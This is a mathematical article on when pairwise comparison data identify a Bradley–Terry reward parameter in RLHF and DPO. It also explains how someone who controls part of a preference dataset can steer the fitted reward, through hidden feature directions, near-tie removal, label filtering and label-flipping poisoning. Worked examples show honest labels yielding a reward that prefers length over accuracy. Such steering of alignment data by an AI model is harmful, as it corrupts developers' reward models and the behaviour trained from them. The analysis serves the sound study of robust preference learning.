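# When Pairwise Comparisons Identify a Preference Parameter, and When a Chosen Dataset Can Steer It

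## The comparison model and what it means to identify a parameter

Pairwise preference learning estimates numerical scores from records of which of two items somebody preferred. The usual model dates from 1929, when Ernst Zermelo used it to rate the players in a tournament. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread through psychometrics, social choice and sports analytics to a newer use, training large language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show a labeller two responses to one prompt, record which one the labeller prefers, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, and train the language model to produce responses that score well.

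Such a dataset can have two problems even when the fitting software works perfectly. The comparisons may leave some of the labellers' preferences undetermined, however many labels are collected. Someone who controls part of the dataset may also be able to arrange it so that fitting produces the reward model they want. These problems arise under different conditions, and a dataset free of one can still be vulnerable to the other.

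### From two responses to a probability

A comparison involves a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. A feature map $\phi$ turns each prompt–response pair into a vector of $d$ numbers, and a parameter $\theta$, also a vector of $d$ numbers, turns these features into a reward: $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this linear reward in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, with $\phi$ known and fixed. They note that in a language model, $\phi$ usually comes from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, so $\theta$ holds the weights of a new final layer. Holding $\phi$ fixed is a simplification that makes the mathematics tractable. Real training often adjusts $\phi$ too, as it did for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

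The feature difference is $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, and the reward gap is $z^\top\theta$. A link function turns the gap into the probability that the labeller prefers the first response. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(z^\top\theta^*), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. A label drawn with this probability, without interference, is an honest label.

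Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and length, and $\theta^* = (2, -1)$. A unit of accuracy adds 2 to the reward and a unit of length subtracts 1. If the first response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the second, then $z = (1, 1)$, the gap is $2 - 1 = 1$, and labellers prefer the first with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If it is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, then $z = (1, -1)$, the gap is 3, and the probability is about 0.95. If it is one unit more accurate and two units longer, the gap is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of $z$ and changes the probability from $p$ to $1-p$.

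The size of $\theta^*$ has only a limited meaning here. Some versions of the model divide the gap by a temperature, a number that describes how inconsistent the labellers are. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that the likelihood then depends only on the ratio of weights to temperature. Labellers with weights $(4, -2)$ and temperature 2 produce each label with the same probability as labellers with weights $(2, -1)$ and temperature 1. Fixing the temperature at 1 sets the scale by convention, but a long $\theta^*$ may still reflect either strong preferences or merely consistent labellers.

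### Fitting the model

Let $a_i = 1$ if the labeller preferred the first response in comparison $i$, and $a_i = 0$ otherwise. For $n$ independent comparisons the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[a_i \log\sigma(z_i^\top\theta) + (1-a_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_i^\top\theta)\big)\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[a_i\, z_i^\top\theta - \log\big(1+e^{z_i^\top\theta}\big)\Big].$$

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, minimise the negative of the right-hand form. They identify this as ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, credit the idea to Springall, who in 1973 made the scores linear in measured covariates.

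The regression has no intercept. An intercept would be a bonus for whichever response happens to come first in the record, and swapping the pair would no longer turn $p$ into $1-p$. (If labellers really do favour the response on the left, the remedy is to add position as a feature.)

Since $\ell$ is concave, it has no false peaks, and a maximum is any point where its gradient vanishes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(a_i - \sigma(z_i^\top\theta)\big)\, z_i = 0.$$

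Each term is a prediction error, the actual label minus the predicted probability, multiplied by the pair's feature difference. At the fitted parameter, these terms sum to zero. Suppose labellers judge 100 pairs with $z = (1,1)$ and prefer the first response 73 times, then judge 100 pairs with $z = (1,-1)$ and prefer the first response 95 times. These two feature differences are linearly independent, so the errors must sum to zero for each one separately, and the predicted probabilities must equal 0.73 and 0.95. The fitted gaps are therefore $\log(73/27) \approx 0.99$ and $\log(95/5) \approx 2.94$. The accuracy weight is half their sum and the length weight is half their difference (first minus second), so the fit is about $(1.97, -0.97)$.

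The same equation is the lever for anyone who wants to move the fit, because changing labels changes where the surprises cancel.

### What cancels, and why DPO is the same model

Any feature that takes the same value for both responses contributes zero to $z$. For example, a third feature measuring the question's difficulty would drop out of every comparison, so no number of labels could identify its weight. More generally, adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every gap unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two rewards equivalent when they differ by such a function, and observes that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities.

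Not knowing $f(x)$ is harmless for RLHF, because Rafailov and colleagues show that rewards differing only by such a term lead to the same optimal policy. A policy is the distribution over responses that a language model produces for each prompt. The term cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also study comparisons across prompts, where the difference $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ stays in the reward gap.

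Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, relies on the cancellation. In ordinary RLHF the developer fits a reward model and then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

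Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over all possible responses and very expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and the troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone, so it vanishes from the gap. What remains is a gap written entirely in terms of the policy. DPO puts that gap into the logistic likelihood and adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, accordingly treat DPO as maximum likelihood in a Bradley–Terry model with an implicit reward.

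The match with the linear model is exact for log-linear policies, which give each response a probability proportional to $e^{w^\top\phi(x,y)}$ with weights $w$. If the reference policy has the same form with weights $w_{\text{ref}}$, the normalising terms cancel and the implicit gap is $\beta(w - w_{\text{ref}})^\top z$. This is the linear Bradley–Terry model with $\theta = \beta(w - w_{\text{ref}})$, so results about fitting $\theta$ also apply to fitting $w$. For a full neural network, the gap is nonlinear in the weights, so results for the linear model apply only approximately.

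### What "identifiable" means

The parameter is identifiable from a set of comparisons if no other parameter gives the same label probabilities on those comparisons. In symbols, if $\sigma(z^\top\theta) = \sigma(z^\top\theta^*)$ for every compared $z$, then $\theta = \theta^*$. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe identifiability as the possibility of recovering a model's parameters from infinite, exhaustive samples. They treat it as a property of the preference model, not the learning algorithm, but it also depends on the comparisons. Fang and colleagues, who criticize much of the literature for invoking identifiability without defining it, make it conditional on which items are compared and on any covariates.

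When the data don't identify the parameter, they still narrow it to the identified set, which contains every parameter that reproduces the observed probabilities. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward "partially identifiable" when several candidates fit equally well even with infinite data.

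In the accuracy and length example, suppose every comparison has $z = (1,1)$. Even unlimited labels then determine only that the two weights sum to 1. The true weights $(2,-1)$ fit, but so do $(0,1)$, which ignore accuracy and reward length. Both give a probability of 0.73 for every pair in the dataset, but on a pair with $z = (1,-1)$ they give 0.95 and 0.27. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that when some Bradley–Terry model is right, the best fit recovers the true preference probabilities on essentially all the pairs that the data distribution compares. Their guarantee does not cover other pairs. Adding comparisons with $z = (1,-1)$ to the example leaves $(2,-1)$ as the only candidate, because the compared differences then span the whole parameter space. Bower and Balzano prove that this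 condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying the parameter.

This definition uses features to score every item with one shared parameter $\theta$. In the original Bradley–Terry model, each item has its own free score, so comparing the scores of two items requires a chain of comparisons linking them. That suits a public leaderboard, where each item is compared many times. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the dataset consists of unconnected pairs. The parameter can still be identifiable because every pair provides information about the same $\theta$. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) makes this point explicitly for disconnected comparison graphs.

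### Three questions to keep apart

The parameter $\theta^*$ is identifiable if unlimited honest labels would determine it. Under the linear model, one can check this from the feature differences, without any labels.

Even when the comparisons identify $\theta^*$, $n$ labels may estimate it poorly. Ten comparisons with $z = (1,1)$ and ten with $z = (1,-1)$ identify the parameter, but the chance that all ten labels on the $(1,-1)$ pairs favour the first response is $0.9526^{10}$, or about 62 percent. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ moves in the direction $(1,-1)$, so no finite fit exists. Fang and colleagues describe the same failure for a player who wins every match, whose estimated score goes to infinity. The usual repair is to penalise large parameters, which makes the fit depend partly on the penalty.

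Steering means arranging a dataset so that the fitted parameter lands on or near a chosen target. Identifiability does not prevent this. Suppose an adversary controls the labels on a large dataset, half of it with $z = (1,1)$ and half with $z = (1,-1)$, and the target is $(0,1)$. The first half needs no tampering, because the target and the true parameter both give the first response a 0.73 probability of being preferred there. In the other half, the adversary must lower the share of labels favouring the first response from 95 percent to 27 percent, which means changing about 68 of every hundred labels in that half. The fit then goes to $(0,1)$ and nowhere else, because the comparisons identify a single parameter. Whether an adversary could change that many labels is a separate question.

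### Four powers an adversary may have

How much an adversary can achieve depends on what it controls. The last column of the table shows whether, for a given $z$, the labels that reach the learner still follow the true probability $\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)$.

| Power | Feature differences | Labels | Do labels still follow the true probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the differences | Adversary picks them | Honest | Yes |
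| Choosing which honest comparisons to keep | Adversary discards some from an existing pool | Honest when collected | Only if the discarding does not depend on the labels |
| Changing labels on fixed comparisons | Outside the adversary's control | Adversary changes some or all | No |
| Choosing both | Adversary picks them | Adversary sets them | No |

Most of these powers are also routine parts of building a dataset. Han and colleagues pick the most informative pairs from a large pool before anyone labels them, to get a better policy from the same labelling budget. An adversary in their position could pick the least informative pairs, or leave out a whole direction of $z$, and every label would still be honest.

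Discarding comparisons after labelling can change the estimated reward gap even when every remaining label is genuine. Of the 100 labels with $z = (1,1)$ above, 73 favoured the first response. Deleting 46 of those 73 leaves 54 labels that split evenly, as if the reward gap were zero. Developers filter labelled data for ordinary reasons. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their training data, Bai and colleagues in 2022 kept only comparisons where the labeller expressed more than the weakest available preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses existing reward models to decide which labelled pairs to keep and which to flip. In a check against human judgement, people agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the flipped ones.

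Realistically, an adversary who only changes labels is a dishonest annotator. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who cannot change the prompts or responses and wants to reach a target reward with as few flips as possible. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) poses the corresponding problem for DPO, which is to find a set of flips that makes the gradient of the loss zero at the target parameter.

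*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can both write new comparisons and label them at will. It also assumes that the attacker can find a pair of responses for any feature difference $z$, at least approximately, which is a strong assumption for real text. The attacker's goal is a policy within a set distance of a target policy. More than one $\theta$ may produce such a policy, so the attacker does not always have to induce one particular $\theta$.

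## Which feature differences determine the parameter

A short linear algebra argument shows how much an adversary can hide by choosing only the comparisons. The same argument applies to datasets that lack a direction by accident.

### The span condition

Suppose the link function $F$ is known and strictly increasing, the labels are honest, and the compared pairs have feature differences $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Then $\theta^*$ is identifiable if and only if these differences span $\mathbb{R}^d$, meaning that every vector of $d$ numbers is a weighted sum of them.

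To prove it, take any $\theta$ that gives the same label probabilities as $\theta^*$, so that $F(z_i^\top\theta) = F(z_i^\top\theta^*)$ for every $i$. A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice, so the reward gaps must agree too:

$$z_i^\top(\theta - \theta^*) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The vector $\theta - \theta^*$ is therefore orthogonal to each $z_i$ and to every weighted sum of them. If the differences span the space, then $\theta - \theta^*$ is one of these sums, so it is orthogonal to itself. Only the zero vector has this property, so $\theta = \theta^*$. If the differences do not span the space, some nonzero vector $v$ is orthogonal to all of them. Then $\theta^* + v$ gives every compared pair the same gap as $\theta^*$, and we cannot distinguish the two with any number of labels.

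Bower and Balzano prove this in their Proposition 1 for the logistic link, with every pair of items available for comparison. The result extends to any strictly increasing link, because the proof uses no other property of the link. It also extends to any fixed set of compared pairs, for which *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* gives an equivalent rank condition.

A dataset needs at least $d$ comparisons to pass, and a million comparisons with the same $z$ count as one. Repeats make the estimate more precise but add no new direction. Anyone with the features can run the check before paying for a single label, by computing the matrix $M = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$. For any vector $v$,

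$$v^\top M v = \sum_i (z_i^\top v)^2,$$

which is zero only when $v$ is orthogonal to every difference. The condition therefore holds exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is positive. (An eigenvalue barely above zero still passes, but then some combination of weights will take a great many labels to estimate.)

Only the feature differences that labellers use help determine the parameter. Bower and Balzano's model allows for people who look only at the features that stand out in a given pair, and the condition then applies to $z$ with the ignored entries set to zero. Take pairs with $z = (2,1)$ and $z = (2,-1)$, where the features are accuracy and length as before. These differences span the plane, but if labellers attend only to the feature on which the two responses differ most, both differences become $(2,0)$ and the labels carry no information about the weight on length.

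### What the comparisons leave open

When the condition fails, the proof also gives the identified set:

$$\{\theta^* + v : z_i^\top v = 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

This is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat through $\theta^*$, with one dimension for each independent direction that the comparisons miss.

Some reward gaps may still be determined even though $\theta^*$ is not. Let $S$ be the span of the compared differences. The labels determine the gap for a new difference $z$ exactly when $z$ lies in $S$. If it does, then $z = \sum_i c_i z_i$ for some numbers $c_i$, and its gap is $\sum_i c_i\,(z_i^\top\theta^*)$, a weighted sum of gaps that unlimited labels would reveal. If it doesn't, then $z$ is the sum of a part in $S$ and a nonzero part $w$ orthogonal to $S$. Every parameter $\theta^* + t w$ fits the data and gives $z$ a gap of $z^\top\theta^* + t\lVert w\rVert^2$. This takes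 every real value as $t$ varies, so the labels are consistent with the first response winning with any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, every comparison has $z$ proportional to $(1,1)$, so the labels determine only the sum of the weights, which is 1. The table gives the probability that labellers prefer the first response under the true parameter and under two others that fit the labels equally well.

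| Feature difference (accuracy, length) | $\theta = (2,-1)$, the truth | $\theta = (-1,2)$ | $\theta = (0.5,0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, in the dataset | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $(2,2)$, in the dataset | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $(1,0)$, never compared | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| $(1,-1)$, never compared | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The parameter $(-1,2)$ reverses the labellers' values by penalising accuracy and rewarding length, yet it predicts every label in the dataset as well as the true parameter does.

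The fitting procedure determines which member of the identified set the learner chooses. If the learner penalises large parameters, the fitted parameter lies in $S$, because removing any component orthogonal to $S$ would shorten the parameter without changing the likelihood. Gradient descent started from zero also stays in $S$, since every step adds multiples of the $z_i$. With unlimited honest labels and a vanishing penalty, both methods end at the orthogonal projection of $\theta^*$ onto $S$, which *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* uses as a standard representative of the identified set. In the example the projection is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the fitted reward gives length a positive weight even though the labellers dislike it.

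An adversary who hides one direction can give the fitted reward the wrong sign on length even though every label is honest. Asking new labellers to repeat the comparisons would not reveal the problem. Neither would testing the reward model on held-out pairs from the same source, because all three parameters in the table do equally well on that test.

Hiding a direction gives the adversary less control than steering would. With honest labels, the two procedures just described can only reach projections of $\theta^*$, and a projection is shorter than the original vector unless the two are equal. Since $(-1,2)$ has the same length as $\theta^*=(2,-1)$ but differs from it, the adversary can't bring these learners to $(-1,2)$ by selecting comparisons. A learner that starts gradient descent from a nonzero point, with no penalty, keeps its starting value in the hidden direction.

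Datasets can also lack a direction without anyone intending to hide it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of comparing poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. A feature that marks a response as code then cancels from every comparison, just as a question's difficulty does. Length cancels in the same way when responses of equal length are paired to stop labellers from favouring the longer one.

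Outside knowledge can shrink the identified set. If a developer knows that labellers value accuracy and dislike length, that rules out both $(-1,2)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. Since the weights sum to 1, a length weight of at most zero means an accuracy weight of at least 1, so the gap on $(1,-1)$ is at least 1 and the probability is at least 0.73. Knowing one weight exactly would determine the other, because the labels already determine their sum.

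The choice of features is a similar restriction. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrated behaviour instead of comparisons. The set of rewards that explain a given behaviour is again one reward plus a linear subspace. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features shrinks this set, sometimes to a single reward.

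### One parameter per item

The original Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a free score, is a special case of the linear model. The vector $\theta$ lists the scores, and a comparison of items $i$ and $j$ has the feature difference $e_i - e_j$, a vector with 1 in position $i$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) write the model this way in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, and their version also allows numerical outcomes such as the margin of a win.

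These differences never span the whole space, because adding a constant to all the scores changes no gap. What else is undetermined depends on the graph with a dot for each item and a line between each compared pair. A vector $v$ is orthogonal to $e_i - e_j$ exactly when $v_i = v_j$, so the vectors orthogonal to every difference are those that are constant on each connected piece of the graph. If the graph is connected, only the overall constant is undetermined. If it has $K$ pieces, $K$ constants are undetermined, and the labels determine no gap between items in different pieces.

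A chain of comparisons works because it is a weighted sum of differences. If labellers compare A with B and B with C, then

$$e_A - e_C = (e_A - e_B) + (e_B - e_C).$$

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73. Both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and A should beat C with probability 0.88, even if nobody compares them.

Analysts remove the free constant by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. On a connected graph, Fang and colleagues note, any constraint $b^\top\theta = 0$ works if the entries of $b$ don't sum to zero. The choice of constraint affects the standard errors of individual scores but not the gaps between scores. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) analyse the estimates under different constraints in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. According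 to Fang and colleagues, that paper recommends the zero-sum constraint because it minimises variance.

When items share feature weights, comparisons can determine the gap between two items even if no chain of comparisons connects them. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* has an example with four items whose features are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Only the first and second items are compared, and the third and fourth, so the comparison graph has two separate pieces. If each item had its own score, the labels would leave a constant free in each piece and could not determine how the first item compares with the third. With shared weights, the labels determine both weights because the feature differences, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ up to sign, span the plane. For example, if the features are accuracy and length and $\theta^* = (2,-1)$, the third item differs from the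 first by $(0,1)$, so its gap is $-1$ and labellers would prefer it to the first with probability 0.27.

This advantage disappears if each item gets a free score on top of its features. The free scores can then absorb any effect of a fixed feature without changing the gap between any two items' total scores. Fang and colleagues point out that such models need either further constraints or features that vary from one comparison to the next, such as which team plays at home.

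### A finite fit needs wins in both directions

If the graph is connected, unlimited honest labels would determine the scores up to a constant, but the labels already in hand may not produce a finite estimate. A theorem that Lester Ford proved in 1957 gives the condition under which they do. As Fang and colleagues restate it, the maximum-likelihood scores are finite and unique, once a convention fixes the constant, if and only if the results are strongly connected, meaning that however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

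Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D. The only other result is that A beat C. The comparison graph is connected and every item has lost at least once. But neither C nor D has beaten A or B, so raising the scores of A and B together always increases the likelihood, and the estimated gap between the two pairs grows without bound. A single win by C or D over A or B would make the gap finite.

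With features, the two conditions differ only slightly in notation. Let $s_i = 1$ if the labeller preferred the first response in comparison $i$ and $s_i = -1$ otherwise.

- The parameter is not identifiable if some nonzero $v$ has $z_i^\top v = 0$ for every $i$.
- The likelihood has no unique finite maximum if some nonzero $v$ has $s_i z_i^\top v \ge 0$ for every $i$. Moving the parameter along such a $v$ never makes any observed label less likely.

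Only the second condition involves the labels. Statisticians call it separation when it occurs in a dataset whose differences span the space. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* stresses that separation can occur even when the parameter is identifiable.

Researchers sometimes use one word for both properties. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, cite strong connectivity as the condition under which the maximum-likelihood scores are identifiable up to a constant. The two properties converge as honest labels accumulate, because every outcome has some chance in the Bradley–Terry model. With enough repeats, each compared pair produces wins both ways, and a connected graph becomes strongly connected. Preference datasets seldom repeat a pair that often, so in practice the conflicting labels must come from different pairs whose feature differences point in similar directions.

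### Nonlinear reward models

For a reward that is nonlinear in its weights, there is no fixed $z$ to test. Han and colleagues use a gradient in its place. Write $u_\theta(e)$ for the reward gap that weights $\theta$ assign to a compared pair $e$, and let

$$g(e;\theta) = \nabla_\theta u_\theta(e)$$

be the vector showing how the gap responds to a small change in each weight. In the linear model $u_\theta(e) = z^\top\theta$, so the gradient is just $z$. Han and colleagues define the identifiable tangent space $H$ as the span of $g(e;\theta^*)$ over all the pairs that one could compare. Moving the weights in a direction orthogonal to $H$ changes no gap to first order, so they confine their analysis to directions within $H$. They also require the pairs actually chosen for labelling to cover $H$, so that no direction in it is orthogonal to all of the chosen gradients. When each response to a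 prompt has its own score, $H$ consists of the changes that sum to zero within each prompt, and the requirement reduces to connected comparison graphs.

The gradient test is only local. If the gradients of the compared pairs span the whole weight space at $\theta^*$, the inverse function theorem guarantees that no other parameter sufficiently close to $\theta^*$ gives the same probabilities, but one further away might. For example, a model with one weight might have a gap of $\theta^2 z$, where $z$ is a nonzero number. At $\theta^* = 1$ the gradient is $2z$, so the test passes, but $\theta = -1$ gives the same gaps. The test can also fail when the parameter is identifiable. At $\theta^* = 0$ the gradient is zero, yet no other weight gives a gap of zero. Unlike the linear check, the gradient test also depends on $\theta^*$, which nobody knows in advance.

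Han and colleagues assume that the expected training loss has a single global minimiser, which rules out distant parameter values that fit equally well. They note that otherwise the fit may converge to different minimisers depending on the optimiser and the starting point. The assumption is strong for a neural network, because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, gives different weights but the same reward for every response. The minimiser can therefore be unique only if the permitted set of weights excludes such copies.

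Large models also fail the span test because they have more weights than the dataset has comparisons. A network with eight billion trainable weights would need at least eight billion comparisons for their gradients to span the weight space. For such a model, it makes more sense to ask whether the labels determine the rewards, even if they don't determine the weights.

Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity for this purpose, which they call the connectivity degree. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of reward functions it is

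$$\lambda = \inf_{r,\,r' \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared}}\big[(\Delta_r - \Delta_{r'})^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(r - r')},$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the gap that $r$ assigns to a pair. The numerator measures how much two reward functions disagree on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of $r - r'$ across the responses to a test prompt, averaged over prompts. If $\lambda$ is zero, the class contains functions that agree on the compared pairs, exactly or as closely as one likes, while differing on the test responses. In the linear model $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. With one score per item it is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which is positive exactly when the graph is connected. Because the definition compares functions across the whole class, it is not confined to a neighbourhood of $\theta^*$,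 and swapped hidden units cause no trouble. The drawback is that for neural networks somebody has to search for the worst pair of functions. Pukdee and colleagues compute $\lambda$ for small two-layer networks, but in general a search that finds no bad pair doesn't prove that none exists.

### When training also changes the features

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical theory, which gives each player a separate score, does not carry over directly when one network scores all prompts and responses. When the network also learns the features, the final weights $\theta$ have no meaning on their own, because multiplying the features by any invertible matrix $A$ and $\theta$ by the inverse of $A^\top$ leaves every reward unchanged.

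More seriously, the span condition can hold in a network's learned feature space even when the data don't determine the preference. Suppose two networks each learn a single feature from the earlier dataset, in which every difference is proportional to $(1,1)$. One learns accuracy plus length, with a final weight of 0.5. The other learns twice the accuracy minus the length, with a final weight of 1. Both give a gap of 1 when $z = (1,1)$, so both fit the labels perfectly. Each has one final weight and nonzero differences in its one feature, so each passes the span test in its own feature space. On a pair with $z = (1,-1)$, however, their gaps are 0 and 3. The data still don't determine how to weigh accuracy against length, but the test misses this because it checks only the final weights, and the ambiguity is now in the choice of feature.

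The test is much more informative when the features come from a model that training does not change. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all four models on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from an existing reward model. UltraFeedback covers general instructions, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety. HH-RLHF had about a fifth of the connectivity to the test set that SHP, the fourth dataset, had, and its accuracy was 74 percent. PKU-SafeRLHF had about an eighteenth, and its accuracy was 75 percent. SHP reached 78 percent even though its learned reward gaps were smaller on average. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82 percent, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, so coverage of the right directions explains only part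 of the accuracy.

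## What must be assumed about how labels are produced

The proof of the span condition recovers each reward gap from a label probability, so the link between them must be strictly increasing and known. The link is not strictly increasing if labellers never err, and developers rarely know the link that real labellers follow. In either case, the parameter may remain undetermined even when the feature differences span the whole space, and an adversary who only picks the comparisons can do more harm.

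### Labels without noise

Suppose labellers always choose the response with the higher reward. A gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 then produce the same label, and repeating a comparison adds nothing. With $s_i = \pm 1$ recording the label as before, and leaving exact ties aside, the identified set is

$$\{\theta : s_i z_i^\top\theta > 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

This set is a cone, so if it contains $\theta$, it also contains every positive multiple of $\theta$. The labels therefore carry no information about the scale of $\theta^*$. They don't determine its direction either, because $\theta^*$ satisfies finitely many strict inequalities, and so does every parameter close enough to it. Only an exact tie would give an equation instead of an inequality.

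In the accuracy and length example, take pairs in which the first response is one unit more accurate and $k$ units longer, so that $z = (1,k)$. With $\theta^* = (2,-1)$ the gap is $2-k$, so labellers accept up to two extra units of length for one more unit of accuracy. Noiseless labels for $k = -1, 1, 1.9, 2.1$ and $3$ place this limit between 1.9 and 2.1. An adversary who leaves out the two near-ties, 1.9 and 2.1, widens the range to between 1 and 3. If the adversary also leaves out 3, only $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ remain, and labellers choose the more accurate response both times. Those labels fit both $(2,-1)$ and $(2,1)$, which rewards length. If labels instead followed a known logistic link, unlimited honest labels on the same two differences would identify $(2,-1)$ exactly.

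The adversary needs to know roughly which pairs are near-ties, but could make a good guess using an existing reward model. Developers sometimes remove such pairs themselves. Bai and colleagues' 2022 filter for weak preferences, for example, would tend to remove them.

The fitting procedure again decides which member of the set the learner chooses. Logistic regression has no finite fit to noiseless labels, but with a penalty that shrinks towards zero, its direction approaches the one that separates the labelled differences by the widest margin, as in a support vector machine. This lets an adversary steer the learner with honest labels. Suppose the only comparisons have $z = (1.9, 1.2)$ and $z = (2.1, 0.8)$. They span the plane, and labellers prefer the first response in both, since the reward gaps are 2.6 and 3.4. The widest-margin direction lies halfway between the two differences, at $(2,1)$,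 so the fitted reward favours length. The same construction can steer the learner to any direction less than 90 degrees from $\theta^*$. With logistic noise and unlimited labels, fitting the same two comparisons would recover $(2,-1)$.

Comparing every pair of outcomes does not always reveal which action is better. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky action has an even chance of winning $r$ or losing 10. Labellers compare outcomes, so they rank winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing for any positive $r$. Yet the risky action is better on average if $r = 11$ and worse if $r = 9$. Comparing the gamble itself with the safe outcome would show which is better, though their average values differ by only half a unit in either case. If labellers' choices had logistic noise, their error rates would also distinguish the two cases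 in principle. They would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if $r = 9$, and about once in 60,000 if $r = 11$.

Knox and colleagues propose that labellers judge decisions instead of outcomes. They prove that if labels depend on regret, which measures how far a choice falls short of the best one available, unlimited labels on all pairs identify the optimal policies even when the labels contain no noise.

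### How many noiseless comparisons are enough

*Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) counts the comparisons needed when labels are noiseless. An agent acts for $H$ steps, with $S$ possible states, $A$ possible actions, and a separate reward for each state–action pair at each step. Labellers compare whole trajectories and prefer the one with the higher total reward. The developer wants to find the set of all rewards that would produce the same preferences over every pair of trajectories. This is a weaker goal than recovering the true reward, because the scale need not be determined, but it still requires correctly ordering the $SA$ state–action pairs at each step.

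A developer who fixes all the queries in advance needs at least $HSA(SA-1)/2$ of them in the worst case, one for every pair at every step, because any two items might be neighbours in the true order, and then only a direct comparison shows which is higher. A developer who chooses each query after seeing the earlier labels can skip pairs whose order those labels already imply. This is a sorting problem, and the lower bound falls to the order of $HSA\log_2(SA)$.

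With 10 steps and 20 state–action pairs, the first bound is 1,900 queries. Sorting 20 items takes at least 62 comparisons in the worst case, so even choosing queries one at a time takes at least 620 over the 10 steps. If the link were known to be logistic, the span condition would require only 19 independent differences per step, or 190 in all, though each would need many labels.

Drago and colleagues also prove that missing one necessary query can produce the maximum error. If a query is removed from any set in which every query is needed, there is an environment where that query compared two neighbours in the true order. The remaining labels then fit both a reward that gives the first neighbour almost nothing and the second almost $R_{\max}$, the largest reward allowed, and a reward that does the reverse, so the two rewards differ by nearly $R_{\max}$.

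The theorem gives the error as $R_{\max}$, which is too high under the paper's own definition of error, the distance from a candidate to the nearest reward with the right preferences. A nearly constant reward close to $R_{\max}/2$ can have any order, so this distance never exceeds $R_{\max}/2$. One well-chosen deletion is still enough to cause an error of $R_{\max}/2$, the largest possible on this measure.

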